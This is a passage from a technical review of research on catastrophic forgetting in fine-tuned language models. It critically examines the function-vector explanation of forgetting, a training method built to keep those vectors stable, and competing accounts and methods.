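The superscript counts the tasks learned so far. When a model's performance on a test fell, the similarity usually fell too, and it tended to rise again when performance recovered. The strongest reported link is for HellaSwag without examples during the first summarisation sequence, where a straight line relating similarity to performance accounts for 87% of the variation in performance ($R^2 = 0.873$). But this result comes from a single panel, and a sequence of five tasks gives only about half a dozen points.

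A larger comparison used 40 points per test, from different models, sequences and stages of training. Vector similarity correlated clearly with five-shot performance on HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and Alpaca. Two simpler measures, the similarity of the last layer's hidden states and the distance between the old and new weights, correlated less strongly with performance.

Object Count showed no apparent correlation. Jiang and colleagues say this is because no forgetting occurred on that test. But Llama3-8b's five-shot score on it fell from 49.47% to 19.79% after the second mixed sequence, so their explanation can't cover every run.

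Even a strong correlation doesn't show whether a shift in the vector causes poor performance or results from it, partly because of how the vectors are made. As in the 2024 paper, Jiang and colleagues average the heads' outputs only over prompts that the model answers correctly. If a tuned model does little better than guess on HellaSwag, many of its correct answers are lucky, and its heads may not have identified the task on those prompts. Averaging over them would produce a different vector, so poor performance could itself cause the vector to shift. Extracting the vectors before and after tuning from the same fixed set of prompts, whether or not the tuned model answers them correctly, would remove this problem.

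Jiang and colleagues also follow the same ten heads throughout, so a vector could shift because part of the computation had moved to other heads. When they ranked the heads again during Llama2-7b-chat's training on summarisation, new ones entered the top ten. They describe the change as slow and small, but they checked only one model and one sequence.

*Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026), from another research group, interprets the same measurement in the opposite way, treating a large change in a function vector as a sign that fine-tuning has damaged or erased the circuit behind a task. Its own fine-tuning method keeps five of the top ten heads and a cosine similarity of 0.95, which the paper offers as evidence that the circuit is intact. A vector can change because its heads no longer recognise the prompt or because they can no longer signal the task, so the change alone can't show which interpretation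 is right.

### Similarity between the old task and the new one

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether function vectors can predict forgetting. Before the model learned a new task, they compared that task's vector with the vector of each general test. Forgetting was greater when the two vectors were less similar. The similarity of last-layer hidden states was not clearly related to forgetting.

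Their explanation is that a large model has enough capacity to build new functions alongside the old ones, but if the new functions are very different, it becomes harder to select the right function for an old prompt. This is a hypothesis, since the comparison shows only that the two quantities are correlated.

Jiang and colleagues contrast this result with earlier work on small networks, which they describe as linking greater similarity with more forgetting. The earlier findings are less simple than that. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on one task and then another, and found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. A simplified model shows why. Suppose the network's features are fixed after the first task and only its last layer keeps learning. Training on the second task then changes the output for an old image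 $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \Theta(x, x')\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $x'$ runs over the new images, $\Theta$ measures how much the features of two images overlap, and $L$ is the loss on the new task. If the tasks use completely different features, $\Theta$ is zero and the old outputs don't change. If the tasks are identical, the outputs change, but in a direction that also suits the old task. Forgetting is worst in between, when the tasks share features but need different answers.

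*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) reports the same peak in two-layer networks when tasks depend on similar features. It also distinguishes similarity in features from similarity in the weights that turn features into outputs, and finds that the two interact in complicated ways.

The language-model result could therefore cover only the part of the same curve where forgetting increases as similarity falls. If the function vectors that Jiang and colleagues compared were all fairly similar, a lower similarity would bring a pair of tasks closer to the peak in forgetting. This is plausible because all the vectors come from the same ten heads and may share components that have little to do with any one task. Testing tasks with nearly perpendicular vectors would show whether forgetting eventually declines again. The similarity measures also differ, since a function vector describes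 what the model should do with a text, while image features describe what the input looks like.

### Adding the old vector and subtracting the new one

To test whether a changed vector causes forgetting, Jiang and colleagues intervened in the tuned models. In the first experiment, they extracted a general test's vector from the original model and added it to the tuned model's hidden state as it answered that test:

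$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \theta^{0}_{\text{test}}$$

This raised HellaSwag performance by 7.3 points on average.

In the second experiment, Jiang and colleagues subtracted the vector of the task the model had just learned. After the fifth task, this raised HellaSwag performance from 39.5 to 49.1. The old skill partly returned even though the subtraction supplied no information about HellaSwag. They conclude that new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them, so forgetting comes mainly from changes in $P(\theta \mid x)$.

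The two experiments support the first half of this conclusion, that part of the old skill survives, better than the second half. One reason is that the recovery is incomplete. If the model in the second experiment was Llama2-7b-chat, which scored about 58 before tuning, subtracting the vector recovered about half of the loss. The other half could be erased skill, or the intervention could be too crude to recover it, since one fixed vector at one layer is unlikely to undo everything that fine-tuning did to the model's recognition of the task. The size of the recovery therefore gives a lower limit on how much of the skill survived and doesn't measure how much was erased.

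The reported gains may also be somewhat too high. For the first experiment, Jiang and colleagues tried adding the vector at layers 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 and reported the best result. Suppose an intervention had no real benefit but changed 20 of the 190 answers at random, from right to wrong or wrong to right. A single attempt would gain nothing on average, but the best of five independent attempts would gain about five questions, or just under 3 points. Picking the best layer could therefore explain a good part of the average gain of 7.3 points, but probably not all of it. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and testing on another would avoid this bias.

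A more basic difficulty is that a function vector can help a model that has forgotten nothing. In the 2024 paper, Jiang and colleagues raised CommonsenseQA accuracy in the original Llama2-7B-chat from 24% to 68% by inserting activations taken from prompts with examples. Part of an improvement in a tuned model may therefore be the usual benefit of making the task clearer. To measure recovery, a researcher would have to subtract the gain the same vector produces in the original model on the same prompts.

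Like the swaps between base and tuned models, that comparison would test $P(y \mid x, \theta)$ directly. Fine-tuning may have damaged the old function somewhat, because in the 2024 figures the tuned model reached 49% with the original vector, well below 68%. But the two experiments may have used different prompts, so the gap is only suggestive.

The second experiment has another possible explanation. A model that has just learned five sentiment tasks may favour words such as "positive" whatever the prompt. Subtracting the new task's vector could weaken this preference in the output without changing which task the model infers. This would also produce the recovery of old answers that Jiang and colleagues observed, but the error would arise after the model had inferred the task. Comparing the tuned model's activations on old prompts, before any intervention, with the vectors of the old and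 new tasks would help to decide between these explanations.

### What LoRA leaves in place

The training method may bias these experiments towards finding that old functions survive. In all of them, LoRA changed only the query and value matrices of the attention heads. The query matrix helps determine where a head attends, and the value matrix determines what information it takes from there. The rest of each layer stayed frozen, including the feedforward networks, which process one position at a time and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

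The additions were also small. Jiang and colleagues used rank 8, which adds about 4 million trainable parameters per task to the nearly 7 billion original weights of Llama2-7b-chat. Such fine-tuning can easily change which information the heads collect from a prompt, and so which function vector they produce. It has far less opportunity to overwrite the computations that the vector triggers, though it could still alter some of them, since attention heads in later layers help produce the answer.

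Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, would be a harder test. No one appears to have repeated the interventions with it, and no independent group seems to have published a replication of the LoRA results. A useful experiment would train the same model on the same sequences, once with each method, until it learned the new tasks equally well, then insert the original vectors. If the vectors restored much less accuracy after full fine-tuning, LoRA would explain part of the apparent survival.

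### Other ways to lose access to a skill

Several research groups have reached the same broad view in other ways. *HyperRepair* (2026), which describes a method for restoring general abilities after fine-tuning, classes task inference, function activation and task alignment as explanations based on how a model accesses knowledge it still has.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that performance often drops because a model's knowledge is no longer aligned with the task, not because the knowledge is lost. In experiments with synthetic data, the first steps of training on a new task were enough to disrupt this alignment. Freezing the model's bottom layers substantially reduced forgetting in four settings.

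The benefit of freezing the bottom layers fits the function-vector account, because a model has to recognise a task before its later layers can perform it. But in the image networks that Ramasesh and colleagues studied, the top layers were the main source of forgetting. Resetting those layers to their earlier weights restored much of the lost accuracy, while resetting the bottom layers did not. The comparison is loose because freezing any group of layers also limits how much the model can change overall.

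Palit and colleagues found a case in which access failed for a different reason. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies in two sets, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists. For example, people in set A might come from one half of the cities and people in set B from the other half. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's lists. Recall of B barely changed, but recall of A collapsed. As training continued, recall of A partly returned, although the new training data contained no facts from A. Recall of A then declined slowly and permanently.

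The collapse occurred because the model learned early in training that answers now came from B's lists, which pushed the internal states for every question in the same direction. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

They found something similar in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model. For each weight matrix in the transformer's layers, they calculated the change made by fine-tuning and removed the single direction that contributed most to it. This restored most of the old facts that the model had stopped recalling, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Much forgotten material can therefore survive fine-tuning that changes all of these matrices, not only LoRA on two kinds of matrix.

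These experiments concern facts rather than function vectors, but they offer a rival explanation for what Jiang and colleagues saw. The old and new questions had the same form, so the model's errors didn't come from performing the wrong task. It still answered with cities, but training had biased it towards the wrong ones. Subtracting the new task's function vector might also work by removing a general bias towards the new answers. The partial recovery of Object Count during summarisation training resembles the return of the facts in set A, though similar curves are weak evidence for the same mechanism.

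The two sets of biographies also show why similarity between old and new facts can have opposite effects on forgetting. The collapse in A, where the answers were unlike the new ones, was deep but mostly reversible. The facts in B did not collapse but slowly eroded, because the new facts competed for the same answers. A test that mainly detects lost access would therefore show more forgetting for dissimilar material, as Jiang and colleagues found, while a test of lasting damage could show more for similar material.

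### When forgetting becomes erasure

A skill that the model retains but no longer triggers can be erased if training continues long enough. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each hidden symbol could expand into any of six interchangeable pairs of lower-level symbols. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six expansions.

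The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, whose share of the output fell from about half to almost nothing. But when a deleted expansion appeared earlier in a text, the models still predicted the next symbol about as well as possible. Their internal states were also nearly the same for texts containing a deleted expansion and texts containing a permitted one with the same meaning. The models lost the ability to predict text after a deleted expansion, and the internal states moved apart, only after orders of magnitude more training.

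When the learning rate was halved, the behaviour took about twice as long to disappear and the underlying representation about four times as long. Luo and colleagues attribute the slower loss of the representation to random changes that accumulate in the weights long after the model has adapted to the new data. Penalising large weights sped up this loss, while pulling the weights towards their original values delayed or prevented it. They report a similar separation between the loss of behaviour and the loss of representation in a transformer pretrained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

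In Jiang and colleagues' function-vector experiments, a sequence of five tasks took only about 1,600 training steps at the reported batch size of 32. Steps in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the models and data are so different. Still, restoring a skill after a short sequence is only weak evidence of what would survive a much longer one.

The artificial language also shows that a skill can disappear from a model's output without being erased, even when $P(\theta \mid x)$ has not changed in the way Jiang and colleagues propose. The models still represented what the context meant, and the early change was in how they turned that representation into the next symbol, which is closer to a change in $P(y \mid x, \theta)$. The distinction between encoding and decoding therefore doesn't fully match the distinction between untriggered and erased skills. Evidence that a skill survives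 doesn't by itself support the claim that the model has inferred the wrong task.

Erasure may also depend on a model's capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that forgetting happens when a model's predictions drift on the kind of text it saw in pretraining, and that a model can learn new material without forgetting only if it has enough capacity. Most of its experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters. A model that small may have to lose old knowledge to store new facts, while a model with 7 billion parameters can probably learn five sentiment tasks without replacing anything. If so, overshadowing is more likely in the models that Jiang and colleagues tested, and overwriting is more likely when the new material is large compared with the model.

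## Training that keeps function vectors stable

If fine-tuning causes forgetting by shifting function vectors, training that keeps the vectors stable should reduce it. Jiang and colleagues developed such a method, function-vector-guided training, and in their tests it preserved most of the in-context ability that models otherwise lost. This fits their explanation, but the method also keeps the model closer to its earlier state in general, which could reduce forgetting whatever the cause. They did not run the experiments that would distinguish the two explanations.

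### Two penalties added to ordinary training

Before fine-tuning starts, Jiang and colleagues choose ten FV heads in the original model, using tasks outside the training sequence. They keep the same ten throughout. Suppose the model's next task, number $j$ in the sequence, is to classify reviews. The method then works as follows:

1. Extract the new task's function vector, $\theta^0_j$, from the original model, using few-shot prompts and the ten heads.
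2. Keep a frozen copy of the model as it was just before this task.
3. For each training prompt $x$, which has an instruction but no worked examples, compare the ten heads' outputs at the last token in the frozen copy, $a_k^{j-1}$, with those in the model being trained, $a_k$. The first penalty is the squared difference:

$$\ell_{FV} = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{A}} \big\lVert a_k^{j-1}(x) - a_k(x) \big\rVert^2$$

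4. Run the frozen copy on the same prompt with the function vector added at layer 9. The second penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the trained model's predictions and those of the frozen copy:

$$\ell_{KL} = \mathrm{KL}\big[P(\cdot \mid x)\ \big\|\ P_{j-1}(\cdot \mid x;\ h_9 \leftarrow h_9 + \theta^0_j)\big]$$

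5. Add both penalties to the ordinary loss on the correct answer, $\ell_{LM}$, and update the weights:

$$\ell = \ell_{LM} + \ell_{FV} + 0.08\,\ell_{KL}$$

The method therefore needs a list of ten heads, one vector per task, and the frozen copy. With LoRA, the copy can share the original weights with the model being trained, so it takes little extra storage. The frozen copy must process each training prompt twice, with and without the vector, but its results don't change during a task, so they could be saved for later passes over the data. The method stores no old training examples and never uses the general tests.

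The first penalty is meant to keep new training from changing which function a prompt triggers. The second encourages the model to learn the new task through a function it already has. With the vector added, the frozen copy performs the new task roughly as the old model would after seeing examples, and the trained model learns to do the same without examples. The Wisconsin group's extra loss also trained a network to answer as if it had a vector, but it changed the vector too, while here the vector stays fixed.

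At a weight of 0.08, the second penalty does little to stop the model from learning a clear label. Suppose the right answer is "negative", but the frozen copy gives it a probability of 20% and gives "positive" 80%. If the trained model raises the probability of "negative" from the same 20% to 99%, its ordinary loss falls by 1.6 and the weighted penalty rises by only 0.12.

The first penalty could in principle shift the damage to other parts of the model. If the ten heads must behave as before on the new prompts, the model has to learn the task through other heads or by changing how later layers respond. If forgetting comes mostly from overwritten computations in those layers, the first penalty alone should do little good and might do harm. Testing that penalty alone would therefore reveal more about the diagnosis than testing the two together.

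### Results with four existing methods

Jiang and colleagues added the penalties to four methods for learning tasks in sequence:

- Incremental LoRA trains a new set of small weight additions for each task and freezes the earlier ones.
- Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.
- Orthogonal LoRA keeps the additions for a new task perpendicular to those for earlier tasks.
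- InsCL, a replay method, mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training data.

They tested Llama2-7b-chat with all four methods on the first classification, generation and mixed sequences and on TRACE. They also used six general tests, up from four in their study of forgetting. Before tuning, the model averaged 49.9 on these tests with no examples and 54.4 with five. The table gives average scores over the four sequences, first without the penalties and then with them.

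| | General tests, no examples | General tests, five examples | Newly trained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental LoRA | 46.7 → 50.8 | 33.5 → 52.6 | 49.7 → 54.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 43.3 → 50.1 | 38.8 → 54.6 | 53.2 → 51.3 |
| Orthogonal LoRA | 43.5 → 50.4 | 30.3 → 54.6 | 49.0 → 52.6 |
| Replay | 46.5 → 50.3 | 40.6 → 51.5 | 55.6 → 55.9 |

Across all sixteen runs, the average gain is 5.44 points without examples and 17.52 with them. The second gain brings in-context performance almost back to where it started, even for methods that had lost 20 points or more.

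The paper gives two sets of results for incremental LoRA on the first generation sequence. The in-context gain is 25.25 points in the main results but 18.97 in the appendix. The table above uses 18.97, which matches the published averages.

Llama3-8b-chat and Mistral-7b-instruct gained less, about 6 points each with in-context examples, but they had also lost less. Jiang and colleagues tested these two models only with incremental LoRA and replay. With those methods, the penalties recovered about 66% of the lost in-context performance in Llama3 and 75% in Mistral, compared with 86% in Llama2-7b-chat. The headline gain of 17.52 points is therefore partly due to the choice of Llama2-7b-chat, which forgot the most of the three.

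### Costs on new tasks and lost improvements

Jiang and colleagues describe the effect on newly trained tasks as negligible, which is fair on average, but the score on trained tasks fell in 9 of the 32 runs across the three models. Incremental LoRA on TRACE, by contrast, improved by 12.13 points, presumably because the model forgot less of the earlier tasks in the sequence.

Six of these losses were below one point. Two larger losses came with replay on the mixed sequence, where Llama2-7b-chat lost 2.22 points and Llama3-8b-chat lost 2.80. The largest came with elastic weight consolidation on TRACE, where Llama2-7b-chat dropped 8.77 points, from 54.22 to 45.45, but gained 6.01 points on the general tests with examples and 2.21 without. Someone fine-tuning the model for the TRACE tasks would probably not want that trade. The drop may have happened because elastic weight consolidation already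 restricts changes to the weights, and two more penalties left too little room to learn. The published score comes from the end of the sequence, so readers can't tell from it whether the model learned the tasks less well or forgot more of them afterwards.

In three runs, all with Mistral, performance on the general tests without examples was lower with the penalties than without them, by 2.41, 1.49 and 0.98 points. These are small differences for six tests of 190 questions each, and any one of them could be chance. In all three runs, training without the penalties had raised Mistral's score above its original level. This happened in only five of the 32 runs, and the penalties did not lower the score in any of the other 27. So the method may hold back improvements as well as prevent losses, as one would expect if it mainly keeps the model close to its original state. Chance could produce a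 similar pattern, since an unusually high score tends to be lower when measured again.

### Whether stable vectors are the reason

Both penalties keep the trained model close to the frozen copy, the first in part of its internal activity and the second in its predictions. Almost any penalty of this kind should reduce forgetting somewhat, so the method's success doesn't by itself show that function vectors were the cause.

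The obvious control is to apply the first penalty to ten random heads in the same layers. If that protected old skills equally well, the FV heads would have no special role. FV heads may change more during fine-tuning than typical heads, in which case the same penalty weight would restrain the two versions of the model by different amounts. Adjusting the weight until both versions learned the new tasks equally well would make the comparison fair.

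A control for the second penalty would leave out the function vector and train the model to match the frozen copy's ordinary predictions. Any advantage of the full method over this control would have to come from the vector.

Jiang and colleagues report neither control, nor a run with only one of the two penalties. They tried six weights for each penalty, from 0.02 to 2, but not zero. They did use random vectors as a control in another experiment. Inserting or removing function vectors changed the original Llama2-7b-chat's answers on four tasks, while random vectors had a negligible effect. This confirms that function vectors influence the original model's answers, but it doesn't test what protects those answers during training.

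The nearest thing to a control is a comparison with model averaging, which mixes the weights of the original model with those of the tuned one and pays no attention to particular heads. Over nine comparisons, the average gains were:

| | No examples | Five examples | Newly trained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model averaging | 3.5 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Function-vector-guided training | 5.7 | 15.9 | 1.8 |

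Model averaging thus gives more than half of the benefit without targeting function vectors. It also reduces the shift in the vectors, so a stable vector can result from staying close to the original weights. The rest of the gain is better evidence for the function-vector method, but the two methods were not tuned equally. Jiang and colleagues searched for good penalty weights but report only one averaging ratio, 0.2. A ratio that gave the original model more weight might have preserved more of its abilities, perhaps with worse performance on the new tasks.

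Jiang and colleagues also show that the vectors for the general tests stay more stable under their method, and they credit this stability for the preserved performance. The measurement is not fully independent of the method, because it uses the same ten heads that the first penalty restrains. The result is still informative, because the penalty applies only to prompts from the new task, yet the vectors also stay stable on prompts from other tasks.

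The second penalty depends on the vector working well at layer 9. In Llama2-7b-chat, all ten heads lie in layers 9 to 16, so the vector is added at about the depth where the model would normally produce it. In Mistral, four of the ten lie in layer 22 or above, and the layers just above layer 9 may make little use of their outputs. Pham and colleagues got better results by distributing the vector over the network than by adding the sum in one place. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) raises the broader concern that tests on a few models leave it unclear how robust steering with function vectors is. If the vector works poorly in some model, the second penalty will mostly train that model to imitate a slightly disturbed copy of its earlier version.

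### Less forgetting without function vectors

Other methods reduce forgetting without using function vectors. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, remove some of the weight changes after fine-tuning, chosen partly by the size of each change relative to the original weight. They report that this limits forgetting to 0.25% while the model keeps 99.67% of its accuracy on the new tasks. They argue that forgetting depends on how the changes overlap with the original weights. Methods based on this idea and on function vectors both work, so their success alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The removed changes might also be the ones that shift function vectors, but nobody seems to have checked.

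*HyperRepair* leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small network that corrects the last hidden state before the model predicts a token. A gate turns the correction on for general questions and off for questions from the new domain. To repair another fine-tuned model without training a new corrector, a second network generates one based on how far that model's activations on 150 general prompts have moved from the original model's. On six models tuned for domains that were not used to train the second network, the method brought general performance to 93.4% of the original level and kept 99.5% of the performance on the new domains.

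The correction comes after the layers that would produce and use a function vector, so it can't work by restoring the vector inside the model. But this is weak evidence against Jiang and colleagues' diagnosis, because the corrector can read the model's middle layers, which may still hold information about the old task, and send that information to the output by another route. The corrector also has about 10 million parameters and learns from labelled general questions, so it may partly relearn what the model lost. Attaching a similar corrector to the original model would show how much of the improvement is recovery.

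### Protecting heads and attention patterns

Some newer methods protect attention heads but choose them differently. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, train different heads for different tasks. Suppose a model has learned task A and now trains a set of heads $S$ on task B. If the weights follow the gradient of B's loss, A's loss changes at the rate

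$$\frac{dL_A}{dt} = -\nabla_S L_A \cdot \nabla_S L_B, \qquad \left|\frac{dL_A}{dt}\right| \le \lVert\nabla_S L_A\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_S L_B\rVert$$

The best heads for B are therefore those with a large gradient for B and a small one for A. Giving the tasks separate heads prevents training on B from overwriting the changes made for A, but performance on A can still drop if A depends on the heads modified for B. Shi and colleagues also find that different tasks rank the heads fairly similarly, so the top heads for different tasks will often overlap.

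Separating the heads reportedly improves retention without preventing the model from learning new tasks. This supports protecting heads in general, but not function vector heads in particular, because a large gradient shows only that changing a head would help with a task, not that the head signals which task to perform.

Their work also shows why random heads are a useful control: without them, readers could credit the ranking for results that training any half of the heads could produce. In a separate experiment on learning single tasks, they trained either the half of the heads with the largest gradients or a random half. Across two Qwen3 models, the high-gradient half did better in nine of twelve comparisons. The random half did better in the other three, which all used the smaller model and included both mathematics tests.

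In models that handle images, researchers have tried to preserve attention itself. *Attention Retention for Continual Learning with Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies shifts in attention to previously learned visual concepts as a primary source of forgetting and proposes a way to prevent them. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) preserve the structure of attention for each skill in models that answer questions about images, and report less forgetting than with strong replay, regularisation and adapter methods. Both approaches resemble the first penalty, since a head's attention determines what information it collects. But a head can attend to the same places and still write something different, so stable attention doesn't guarantee a stable function vector.

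*SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) also studies models that combine images and text, but it separates two kinds of forgetting. In superficial forgetting, the model may still have the knowledge but no longer answers in the expected way, for instance because recent training favoured another style. In essential forgetting, the model has lost the knowledge. *SEFE* addresses superficial forgetting by training on more varied answer styles, and essential forgetting by penalising changes to important parts of the LoRA weights.

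The same distinction would help to interpret the gains from function-vector-guided training. The penalties may mainly keep the model answering multiple-choice questions with a valid option. One could check this by counting how often each model gives a valid option, then comparing the models' accuracy when they must choose among the listed options.
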